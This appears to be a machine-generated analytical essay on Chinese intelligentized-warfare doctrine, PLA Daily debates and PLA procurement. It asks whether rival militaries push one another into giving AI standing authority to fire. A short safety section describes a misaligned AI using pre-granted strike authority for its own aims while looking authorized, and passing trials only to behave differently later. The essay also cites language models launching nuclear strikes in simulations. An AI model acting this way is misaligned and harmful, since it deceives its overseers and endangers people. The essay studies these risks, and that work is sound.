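# Chinese intelligentized warfare doctrine, rival militaries and the pressure to give AI command authority

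## The claim that rivals push each other into giving AI command authority

In April 2026 the American military approved a revised manual on choosing targets, which gives "the speed of future warfare, along with our adversaries' own advances in AI" as reasons why American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon has not released the manual, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the report. The manual's reasoning reflects a common claim that a country may have to hand decisions to machines because its rivals are getting better at using them. A stronger version of the claim describes a ratchet, in which each side's delegation to machines prompts the other's, and steps back are rarer or harder than steps forward.

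The rivals are the United States, China and Russia. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. PLA writers expect AI to transform both war and command, and Russian officials make similar claims. American planners cite these Chinese and Russian views when they argue for faster automation. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, told reporters that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. He called geopolitical competition a serious obstacle to regulating it. That is a weaker claim than saying rivals push each other into giving AI command authority, since rivalry could hamper regulation without causing them to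 do so.

### The PLA's three stages of war

Chinese military thought divides modern war into stages by dominant technology. In mechanized warfare, engines, armor and massed firepower decide the outcome. Informatized warfare depends on networks, sensors and precision weapons, and intelligentized warfare builds AI into weapons, networks and command. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military debates and traces the Chinese scheme to Marxist philosophy, in which the way people fight reflects material conditions.

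The PLA and the Party leadership decide which "form of warfare" prevails, and they base the guidelines for China's military strategy on that finding and on a judgment about where the main danger lies. The current guidelines name informatized warfare and focus on Taiwan and the South China Sea. Intelligentized warfare is the expected next form. China's published military strategies of 2015 and 2019 mention AI briefly, as part of a coming change. In 2022 Russia's Ministry of Defence adopted a concept for using AI in its forces, but Puranen and Kukkola note that China has published no strategic document devoted to military AI. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on journals, textbooks and the PLA's newspaper, where officers often write about a future they expect.

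Algorithmic warfare is a looser term for war in which the quality and speed of the algorithms that process data and propose or make decisions are considered decisive. Both terms leave open who makes the decisions. The PLA could use AI in every sensor and headquarters while still having an officer approve each shot.

### One strike under three arrangements

Suppose a missile battery guards a stretch of coast, and its software, searching drone video and radar returns, finds an enemy rocket launcher.

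In the first arrangement, the software shows the launcher on a screen and proposes a strike, which goes ahead only if the duty officer approves it. This is decision support, in which software sorts information or proposes options and a person makes the decision.

In the second, the same software finds the same launcher, but the screen shows a countdown, and the battery fires at zero unless she cancels. This is delegation, because the software now makes a decision that a person used to make.

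In the third arrangement, her commander signed an order the previous evening allowing the battery to strike any launcher inside a marked square, ten kilometers on each side, until dawn. The software fires while the officer is asleep or jamming has cut her link. The battery is acting on standing authority, which is permission given in advance for a system to act within set limits without approval of each action. Strictly speaking, the second arrangement also relies on standing authority, but it includes a way to stop the strike.

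People usually describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. A human in the loop starts each action, as in the first arrangement. A human on the loop watches and can stop it, as in the second. A human out of the loop does neither. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, that would exclude even the third arrangement, since a commander drew the square. It is more useful to ask whether anyone starts, or could stop, a particular strike.

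The Pentagon classifies these arrangements differently. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The second arrangement is therefore already autonomous, of a subtype the directive calls "operator-supervised". The third depends on how the commander worded his order. If he named the four launchers that a drone spotted at dusk, a person has selected the targets, and the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if the software chooses when to fire. If he named a type of launcher, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count naming a general class of targets as selecting them.

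The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and approval at the same level before fielding, while some operator-supervised defensive systems need neither. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definitions unless the person who activated the system counts as being in the loop.

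The 2012 US definition of autonomous weapons has been widely used in international debate because states had no agreed definition, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In July 2026, Tan (2026) still saw no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. States settled on basic elements of a definition that September, Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports, though terms such as "human in the loop" remain military and policy shorthand and have no universal legal standing.

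Decision support can also become delegation without any change to the software. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander who must answer for AI target recommendations he did not produce and cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". An officer who approves every recommendation under those conditions makes the decision in name only. The American directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes strikes can fall outside it.

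The battery's equipment may be identical in all three arrangements, with only a setting and a signed authorization changing. Having a capability, writing about using it and authorizing a machine to decide are separate facts, and the last is the hardest to observe from outside. Even wreckage may show only what a weapon could do, not what its operators had authorized. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators who examined the debris concluded that operators had sent the drone toward the station and that it had then used AI to pick out a specific target, apparently propane tanks. If the operators chose the station as their target and the software chose only where to hit it, the strike was close to semi-autonomous under the American definition. If they chose an area and left the rest to the drone, it was autonomous. The debris does not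 show which of these their orders allowed.

### Why standing authority matters for AI safety

People who work on AI safety worry about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers and users did not intend. Much of the worry concerns how such a system would gain power. It might have to deceive its operators, break into other computers or persuade somebody to give it access, and people have a chance to catch it at each step. A misaligned system that already holds standing authority doesn't need to take those steps. In the third arrangement, the commander has already given the system missiles and permission to use them during the hours of darkness, so a strike that serves some other aim looks authorized until somebody checks what it hit.

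The danger depends on the limits placed on the AI's authority and on the kind of system. A battery confined to one map square until dawn can do only limited damage, whereas standing authority over a whole theater's missiles, or over retaliation, would be far more dangerous. Software that matches images to a template of a launcher probably has no meaningful aims, and its failures will be ordinary technical errors. The concern grows as armed forces connect AI agents with more general abilities to targeting. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the department was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, while keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision.

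Existing safeguards address part of the problem. The 2023 directive requires that people be able to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behavior, which helps if someone notices in time. Its open-ended list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming and decoys, but not a system with aims of its own. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department partly because it insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better test scores would answer that objection more easily than they would answer concerns about misalignment, because a misaligned system can perform reliably in every trial and still pursue the wrong goal once the stakes or the surroundings change.

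### Five links

As a claim about cause and effect, the ratchet breaks into five links:

1. A rival writes about delegating decisions to machines, or actually delegates them.
2. The other side notices.
3. The other side reads what it has noticed as delegation.
4. It loosens its own rules for that reason.
5. It does not later reverse the step.

For the process to be a ratchet rather than a single reaction, the second country's looser rules must also start the same chain of events in its rival.

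Military texts are evidence mostly about the first half of the first link. They show what officers think about and what their editors will print. Purchases, prototypes and exercises show more about practice, and combat evidence shows more still, though it can be ambiguous, as with the Zaporizhzhia drone. Orders and rules of engagement would be decisive, but armed forces seldom publish them.

The second link, that rivals notice each other's moves, is easier to establish. Puranen and Kukkola describe the United States, China and Russia as having developed their forces by watching one another, especially in smaller wars from Kosovo in 1999 to Ukraine. In June 2026, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* ("Media: Pentagon allows AI to play a greater role in future military target selection"), published by the Chinese-language service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, summarized the American targeting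 manual. It rendered the manual's phrase "human monitoring" as human control, which implies less authority for the AI and makes the second version in the battery example look like the first. A rival's readers may therefore notice a step but misjudge its size, though it is unclear whether PLA planners rely on such summaries.

One test of the third link is how each side describes the other. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of U.S. Army Futures Command, told Schogol, a reporter at the news site Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, while the American military does not. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. A country could put such a weapon at a border post and still leave every important decision to its generals, so the example supports a narrower conclusion than his. Analysts often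 warn against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks or acts as one's own side does. Coffman may be making the opposite mistake by assuming that rivals are less restrained. Either mistake could help push rivals into steadily more automation, because an officer who wants it may assume that his opponent does too, while one who trusts his own side's restraint may doubt everyone else's.

The fourth link is the hardest to establish, because it requires both a dated rule change and evidence of the motive. Dated changes are not hard to find. Paul Scharre, annotating the 2023 directive for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the older text required measures to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, while the new one requires measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. He called this a softer requirement. The edit does not show the motive, but drafts,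 memoranda and testimony may. Researchers can use formal models to work out when a rival's delegation would make it advantageous to delegate too, and survey experiments and war games to test whether people respond to a rival's move at all, but these methods cannot show why a particular office changed a particular sentence.

Puranen and Kukkola report that Vladimir Putin argued in 2020 that Russia should make AI development a military priority to counter American and NATO advantages. This is good evidence that rivalry drives investment in AI, but not that it leads militaries to give AI command authority. A country could spend heavily on AI without letting it order strikes.

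Evidence on the fifth link has to come from history and from attempts to tighten rules. One current attempt is in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill, which would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the provision becomes law, American rules will have tightened in one respect while rivals' AI improved. If it fails, that will be weak evidence for a ratchet, since bills fail for many reasons.

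Some links can hold while others fail. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. But people could lose control of decisions even if the chain broke. An army whose drones lose contact under jamming has a reason to let them finish an attack alone, whatever its rival does, and the April 2026 sentence puts the speed of war ahead of adversaries' AI. The later links can also operate when the first is false. A general who wrongly believes that a rival has handed over its launch decisions can still loosen his own rules in response, which gives the rival a real change to notice.

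## What Chinese military texts say about machines and command

In April 2019 three researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science argued in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, that software should hold command authority, including permission to open fire, in some kinds of combat. Twelve days later an author at the army's armored forces academy wrote in the same newspaper that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders" of war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study for the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, describes both articles.

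Chinese military texts can be quoted in support of either view, so it matters who published a text and whether its author was predicting that machines will take over decisions, recommending it, or authorizing it. Chinese officers often predict this and sometimes recommend it. Authorization would require an order or a regulation, and none of the texts discussed here is one.

### Which texts carry weight

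The most authoritative texts are government and Party leadership documents and the statements of Xi Jinping. In its July 2019 defense white paper, the government wrote that war was moving toward informatized warfare and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Observers regard this as the first official use of "intelligentized warfare", according to Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business publisher. In 2020 the Party's Central Committee made the combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization its guideline for building the armed forces, and it still applies.

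No Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare. The definition usually used instead comes from Senior Colonel Li Minghai, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University. He calls it integrated warfare that rests on an "internet of things" (a mass of networked devices) and uses intelligentized weapons and matching methods of fighting. It takes place on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain is the perceptions and judgment of the people on each side. Li's definition covers networks, weapons and places to fight, but not who makes decisions, so the Party could carry out its guideline in full without delegating any decisions to machines.

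Outsiders know Xi's own view partly at second hand. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from the American research organization CNA, summarized an article reporting that Xi had determined that humans, not machines, are the decisive factor. This is old Party teaching. An earlier CNA survey of Chinese writing (2021) found many authors drawing on Marxist and Maoist lessons to make the same point, arguing in part that even advanced weapons need people to invent and design them. By that argument, a person who designs a weapon is a decisive factor even if nobody approves its shots, so the slogan limits delegation less than it first appears to.

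The text of China's military strategic guidelines would resolve the most questions, but the Central Military Commission has not published it in recent years. The nearest public substitute is *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that China's National Defense University uses to train senior colonels and higher-ranking officers. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the U.S. National Defense University, compared the 2017 and 2020 editions in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. He calls the books teaching material rather than doctrine, but thinks their authors probably had access to classified papers, including the guidelines.

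The 2020 edition added passages on the "rapid development of military intelligentization" and described its features as steadily more apparent in informatized wars. Most chapters on the individual services made intelligentization a requirement for new capabilities. The navy, for instance, needs progress on "intelligentized equipment". The additions Wuthnow reports concern the character of war and what the PLA should build, not who may order a strike.

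Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the same textbook a decisive doctrinal turn that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm. Wuthnow saw no fundamental rethinking of strategy, and his reading fits the quoted passages better because the textbook still describes informatized wars with intelligentized features. *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, from the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, calls a textbook's influence on PLA leaders "almost impossible to gauge".

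Journals and newspapers carry less authority than the textbook. *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, took up machine command early. In April 2016, weeks after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it published a summary of a workshop on the match and on AI in military decision-making.

Far more of the debate takes place in *PLA Daily*. The Central Military Commission controls the paper, most of its readers are serving soldiers, and it has been on public sale since 1987. Its theory pages include a column on intelligentized warfare that had run more than seventy installments by April 2023. Lim (2026) points out in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in the paper without institutional approval. That approval is a loose endorsement, though, since the editors passed both of the April 2019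 articles. A single article therefore shows only that the editors found its argument permissible, while a position they print year after year without revising it probably reflects what the institution wants soldiers to hear.

Authors also differ in standing. Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote on artificial general intelligence in 2025, was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Li Fenglei, who predicted "machine-led warfare" in a 2018 journal article, worked at an institute of a state-owned missile manufacturer. Li expected machines to take over tactical combat while people withdrew to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns. He may be right, but his employer would have a commercial interest in that change.

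### What officers write about decisions

The usual argument for giving machines a larger part in command begins with speed. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that the OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of how combatants make decisions, took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. At that speed, the contributor wrote, decisions based only on a commander's experience look slow-witted.

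Such figures measure how quickly a force can hit a target once it has seen it. They are a poor guide to how long a general has to choose a plan of campaign. The last entry also weakens the case for delegation, because the cycle had shrunk to almost nothing while people were generally still flying Azerbaijan's armed drones and firing their weapons in 2020.

Other officers wrote about how machines would change command decisions. Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that the vertical chain from high command to units in the field would stop working, because no human brain can absorb so much changing information. He wanted software to analyze the current situation and prompt commanders to decide, with "human-machine collaborative decision making" as the normal method. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors went further in 2020. They wrote that command software in informatized war is an external tool that supplements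 a commander's thinking, but that in intelligentized war a "command brain" will fuse with the commander's own brain and the two will decide jointly.

The term "joint decision" leaves unclear who decides, since the officer in the coastal battery who approves every recommendation is also deciding jointly with her software. Dong's proposal is clearly decision support. Xu and his co-authors made a vaguer prediction, and a PLA engineer could build a system that fits it with or without a person's approval at the end. Iida noticed that PLA authors used at least three Chinese terms for the arrangement and took this as a sign that they had reached no consensus about it.

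Some Chinese military writers have described a future in which machines make many or all of the decisions in war. In a 2016 article, Chen Hanghui of the army's command college in Nanjing expected combat to speed up until human minds could no longer follow it, after which people would have to give machines much of the power to decide. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, named her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* after this idea. Li Minghai wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2019 that if neural networks kept advancing, AI might deepen its self-awareness and take strategic decisions "entirely without human involvement", in Iida's paraphrase. Both writers were making predictions, and Li did not claim that the advances his prediction depended on were close.

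Predictions are hard to separate from recommendations in this literature, however. Chinese military writers see changes in the form of war as products of history, and believe an army that fails to adapt to them will suffer. An officer who calls a development inevitable is therefore usually also telling his readers to prepare for it. Some writers want the army to shape future wars as well as prepare for them. *Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025) cites a 2016 commentary by a PLA author titled "First-class militaries design wars". An army that intends to design the next war may treat a forecast of machine command as a plan to carry out.

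The clearest recommendation to delegate command to machines appears in an April 2019 article by Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science. They divided command into three levels and proposed a different arrangement for each.

| Level | What AI should do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Hold command authority in air defense, missile defense and network defense, with the choice of targets and permission to attack passing to it | Direct command where politics is sensitive, the objective is special or the environment is complex |
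| Campaign | Take over part of operational planning, assignment of tasks, target selection and allocation of resources | The remainder |
| Strategic | Assist | Personnel, when fighting starts and ends, weapons that can cause mass casualties, and every final decision |

Under this proposal, an air defense battery would hold standing authority to fire. Yuan and his co-authors believed that the transfer of tactical authority to AI was already accelerating, and they recommended that it go ahead in these defensive roles. According to Iida, they argued that people react too slowly and that this causes command to fail. Their argument did not depend on what the United States had delegated to AI or what American rules allowed.

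American policy likewise exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, as long as an operator supervises them. Iida does not say whether Yuan and his co-authors wanted a supervisor who could stop the weapon. Their exceptions could also narrow the proposal considerably. Almost every engagement in a war over Taiwan would be politically sensitive, because foreign warships would be nearby and airliners might still be flying. If PLA commanders applied the exceptions strictly, they would keep direct control of most shots in such a war, which is the main focus of China's current military strategy.

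The 2019 scheme fits a common view among Chinese writers. CNA found that most of them expected people to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at tactical levels. An officer with this view can consistently argue that humans must stay in charge of war and that a battery should fire on its own.

In 2022 another *PLA Daily* author published an article titled "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems". As summarized by Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022) in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, the author argued that technical progress will push armed forces toward commanding autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and that the human in the loop is an intermediate stage. This is a prediction about armed forces in general. But if approval of each action is only a stage,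 a commander who insists on it is holding up progress, and the argument gives little reason to keep the requirement for long.

The same CNA newsletter covered a second *PLA Daily* article, in which a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy argued that people would stay integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology through planning to execution. The two authors may disagree less than they seem to, because a person can take part at every stage by planning an operation and then watching it on a screen, without approving any individual shot.

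Writers on unmanned weapons tend not to discuss command. In a 2019 article on drone swarms, Chai Shan described platforms that organize themselves, adapt and communicate under the control of swarm algorithms. Later that year, Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming (who also co-wrote the three-level scheme) described unmanned systems that would autonomously search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack. Both articles describe what the machines will be able to do after launch. They do not address whether an officer approves the target beforehand or could call the swarm back, which depends on the orders that send it out.

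On New Year's Eve 2024, a contributor to *PLA Daily* took a firmer position, writing that AI cannot replace human decision-makers because it lacks self-awareness, and that it must enhance "rather than replace" human agency, as quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). This argument against delegation depends on AI lacking self-awareness, which Li Minghai had imagined it acquiring, so the two officers could agree on the principle and still disagree about how long it will hold.

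*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the editors' introduction describes as intelligence on a par with that of humans, could hold the authority to fire weapons. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who both taught at the National Defense University's joint operations college, saw a bad outcome either way. Withholding the authority would make the weapons much less effective as a deterrent, while granting it would leave life and death to machines. They cited an American study of simulated crises in which language models launched nuclear attacks without warning. They also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who warned that he knew of no case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. They concluded that AI must stay under human control and in line with human values.

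Their text comes closest of these to describing a ratchet, although they never argue that China should loosen its own rules. They expected AGI to favor the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defense. This would create a security dilemma, where each side's attempt to make itself safer threatens the other. They ended by urging readers to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that has it. Some writers in the 2021 survey had made a similar point about ordinary AI. According to the full study, CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, they thought that rapid autonomous strikes would favor whoever moved first, and that cheap robots would make war more likely by reducing casualties and expense.

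There is little sign that the 2025 article changed anything. Its English translator, writing on the forum LessWrong, found no visible follow-up. PLA writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and using the Chinese language model DeepSeek. Still, the paper's editors were willing to print a retired or senior officer's fear of losing control of machines, and to leave his questions about firing authority unanswered.

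### Lim's count of *PLA Daily* articles

Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, assembled more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. He searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and counted the articles that matched, since someone reading them one at a time may pick the striking ones. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person, not a machine, the final decision or the responsibility for it.

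| | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles reserving the final decision for a commander | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | up 1.4 points |

Lim stresses the second row and writes that the more the paper covers intelligent warfare, the more often it places a human at the end of the chain. This is true of the totals, but the share, which he does not give, barely changes. If the articles are treated as independent draws, a difference in share that large between two years would arise by chance about one time in ten. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the affirmation became only slightly more common among them.

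The nearly flat share is evidence against the idea that growing excitement about AI has pushed the commander out of the paper, and against the idea of a new campaign to rein in machines. The share would have fallen in the first case and risen in the second. The editors seem to have kept using a standing formula as coverage of AI grew. About 94% of the 2025 articles on AI do not contain it, but most of these probably had no reason to, since a report on supply drones need not discuss who commands.

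Lim's method could err in both directions. He relied on keywords instead of reading and classifying each article by hand, and says the numbers show how often the paper uses a way of framing the issue. One of his example phrases for affirming human authority is "human-in-the-loop". The author who called the human in the loop an intermediate stage also used that phrase, so the search may have counted a prediction that humans would leave the loop as support for keeping them in it. The 2019 article with the three-level scheme raises a bigger problem. It kept every final decision at the strategic level for people, which would count as affirming human authority, but it also gave tactical fire to machines.

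He found almost no support in the corpus for what he calls the substitution thesis, the idea that AI should make up for weak commanders by taking over their authority. But officers can reject substitution unanimously and still favor letting a missile battery fire by itself, because they don't see the battery's software as a replacement for a commander. Comparing the number of articles that recommend tactical delegation with the 153 would give much better evidence about the first link in the ratchet than the 153 alone.

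### Why Party control pulls both ways

The Party's demand for absolute leadership over the PLA gives China's leaders a stronger motive to trust machines than most other governments have. Generals have patrons, rivals and careers, and one who builds a following may plot against the leadership, a risk that current targeting software does not pose. Lim reports that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul think the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may turn to AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim adds that Xi has been removing his most experienced commanders while investing in these systems.

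AI can also move decisions up the chain of command. According to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, Chinese theorists write that collaboration between humans and machines will immeasurably improve the PLA's centralized decision-making. Mayer reads the 2020 textbook as presenting AI as a way to speed up central decisions, not delegate them. He is a doctoral student in business and his article is short, so his reading is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the theorists. When a headquarters in Beijing uses software to direct a ship that its captain used to direct, authority moves from the captain to people at headquarters, not to a machine.

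The same distrust could nonetheless favor giving software some standing authority. If the Central Military Commission worried that a local officer would hesitate, exceed his orders or reinterpret them, it could set the limits itself and have software apply them exactly. The battery in the earlier example would then fire inside a square that Beijing had drawn, and no lieutenant would have a say. The leadership might see this as tighter control, although nobody in Beijing would have approved the particular shot either.

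Responsibility is a reason to keep humans in command. A *PLA Daily* author argued in 2025, according to Lim, that AI cannot settle who holds command authority because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. The Party governs its army by appointing, promoting, disciplining and purging people, and none of these methods works on a program. If a battery shoots down an airliner, the Party can punish the officer who signed the order, but punishing the software would neither affect it nor deter anyone else. Because the Party keeps order through personal accountability, it has good reason to want a named person responsible for each important decision.

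It is also uncertain how long software will remain loyal. Rong and Hu repeated to PLA readers Hinton's warning about systems clever enough to escape supervision. A leadership that adopts AI for its loyalty would have to be sure that this loyalty will last as AI becomes more capable, and Rong and Hu were not sure that it would.

The Party's interest in control thus seems to favor roughly the division between human and machine decisions that Yuan and his co-authors proposed in 2019. The Party loses little by letting software act when the action is fast and its limits can be fixed in advance, and it may gain obedience. But it wants a person it can hold to account for any decision that could start a war or embarrass the leadership, which is consistent with the exception for politically sensitive cases.

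*PLA Daily* authors usually defend the commander's role on operational grounds. In Lim's corpus, arguments from the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber arguments from Party leadership by well over 20 to 1. Lim warns against reading much into the ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate spheres in the Chinese military. An officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending his own profession against encroachment by algorithms or political officers, and operational language is the safer way to do that.

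### How far to believe the newspaper

On one reading, the commander formula is a limit that the PLA means to keep. It was in the paper by 2018, well before foreign governments were pressing hard on military AI, and it rests on Party teaching much older than the technology. PLA officers also have practical reasons to keep the decision themselves, because they doubt the technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) is a full report on what Chinese writers see as the technical obstacles to intelligentized warfare. Lim counted some 340 articles that link AI to the quality of its data, with the annual number rising from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some of these articles warn that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

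Other articles in the same newspaper count against a second reading, that the formula is meant to reassure foreigners. The editors know that outsiders read the paper, and the New Year's Eve article was quickly reported in English under headlines about what China's military had warned. But they also printed, in the same Chinese-language pages, a proposal to give software permission to fire and a forecast that approval of each action would prove a passing stage. A government trying to appear restrained to Americans would have held those back. Rong and Hu's argument about deterrence even suggests a reason to mislead in the opposite direction, since a force that wants its enemies to fear its weapons gains by letting them think it has delegated more than it has.

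The third reading is that the formula shows only what censors allow. An officer who thinks AI would command better than the Party's generals cannot easily say so in the Central Military Commission's newspaper, particularly after Xi has declared people the decisive factor. Lim treats the formula as evidence of "institutional commitment" and not of sincerity. The newspaper covers faulty training data in technical detail. It also covers fabricated data, a term that appeared 6 times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet in the 57,000 articles, Lim found none saying that frightened officers send up false reports and that the PLA's AI will learn from them. He could not tell from published sources whether officers fail to see the connection or dare not print it.

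These readings can all be partly true, and their importance varies with the level of command. *PLA Daily* is a nearly useless guide to private opinion on whether machines should replace senior commanders, because one side of the argument is probably unprintable. But its editors have let officers argue openly for delegating tactical fire since at least 2019, so the paper is better evidence of what officers think on that question. Officers fairly clearly think machines should do the shooting where people are too slow.

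## Chinese purchases, prototypes and exercises

In 2023 and 2024 the PLA published more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied them, and none of the requests they describe specifies who or what may open fire. This is to be expected, because a request describes what a machine must be able to do, and commanders decide later what to let it do. Purchases are therefore good evidence of the capabilities the PLA wants but poor evidence of how much authority it means to give them. Prototypes and exercises are better evidence of authority, because someone has to decide what the software controls during a test.

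### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) based *China's Military AI Wish List* on public tenders, requests for quotations and notices of intent to buy. They used keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger set, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset, checking the Chinese text of the requests they analyzed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data collection and labeling, as well as hardware that might run AI, so the 9,000 documents cover virtual-reality platforms and factory equipment along with software for finding submarines.

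The study does not count requests by technique or military task, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. It therefore gives no shares for decision support, drone swarms or weapons that choose their own targets. It also leaves most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles, the ones most likely to involve swarms and armed drones, for a later paper. As a result, it covers headquarters software and sensors in detail but includes very little on weapons that fire on their own.

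Some of the requests for decision support were for software that would combine news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At least one was for a system to help commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad. The PLA also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. No operator can steer 80 aircraft individually, so software would have to do most of the flying and perhaps decide which aircraft goes where, though a person could still approve every strike.

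The requests about targeting bear most directly on command authority. American doctrine splits targeting into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose the weapon and the moment, engage, and assess the damage. Most of the requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment. Requests were scarce for the fourth and fifth steps, which include permission to fire. This gap is not evidence of restraint, because although the PLA may keep those steps for people, it is at least as likely that the study missed the relevant contracts. The study covers only public documents, which the PLA published largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, and would miss secret contracts with the state arms makers.

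The evidence on swarms is thinner. Probasco and her co-authors found requests for communications within swarms of mixed unmanned vehicles. In a March 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, reproduced in QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), they state that the PLA is developing swarms of aerial drones that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. The research that comes closest to autonomous engagement is PLA-linked work on lethal swarms for city fighting, particularly over Taiwan, which could strike with minimal human oversight. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat about it. But "minimal" could mean that an officer names a building before launch, or that nobody chooses anything once the swarm has taken off, and that difference is as large as the one between the coastal battery's arrangements.

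Secondhand accounts tend to attribute more authority to the machines than the original sources do. The Georgetown researchers' essay describes AI that assists and speeds up decisions. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes the essay, introduces it as covering "autonomous decision-making systems". An American planner who read only that introduction could conclude that the PLA had asked for machines that decide. The third link in the ratchet describes this sort of misreading, which can happen without any action by a Chinese officer.

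A request for bids is also several steps away from a weapon in service. A company has to win the contract and build something that works in trials. The PLA then has to buy it in numbers, train people to use it and issue orders about what it may do. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues read them as experiments, with low expectations for each one. They say they cannot tell which projects produced anything the PLA adopted. The Foreign Affairs essay goes further and claims that the PLA "is delivering", which requests for bids cannot establish.

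Contracts come later in the purchasing process. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA draws on civilian suppliers, using 2,857 award notices, by CSET's count, from the same two years. An award shows that the PLA committed money, but not that the product worked. The requests are also hard for outsiders to recheck, because they have gone offline and the researchers withheld citations due to the documents' sensitivity.

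### The virtual commander

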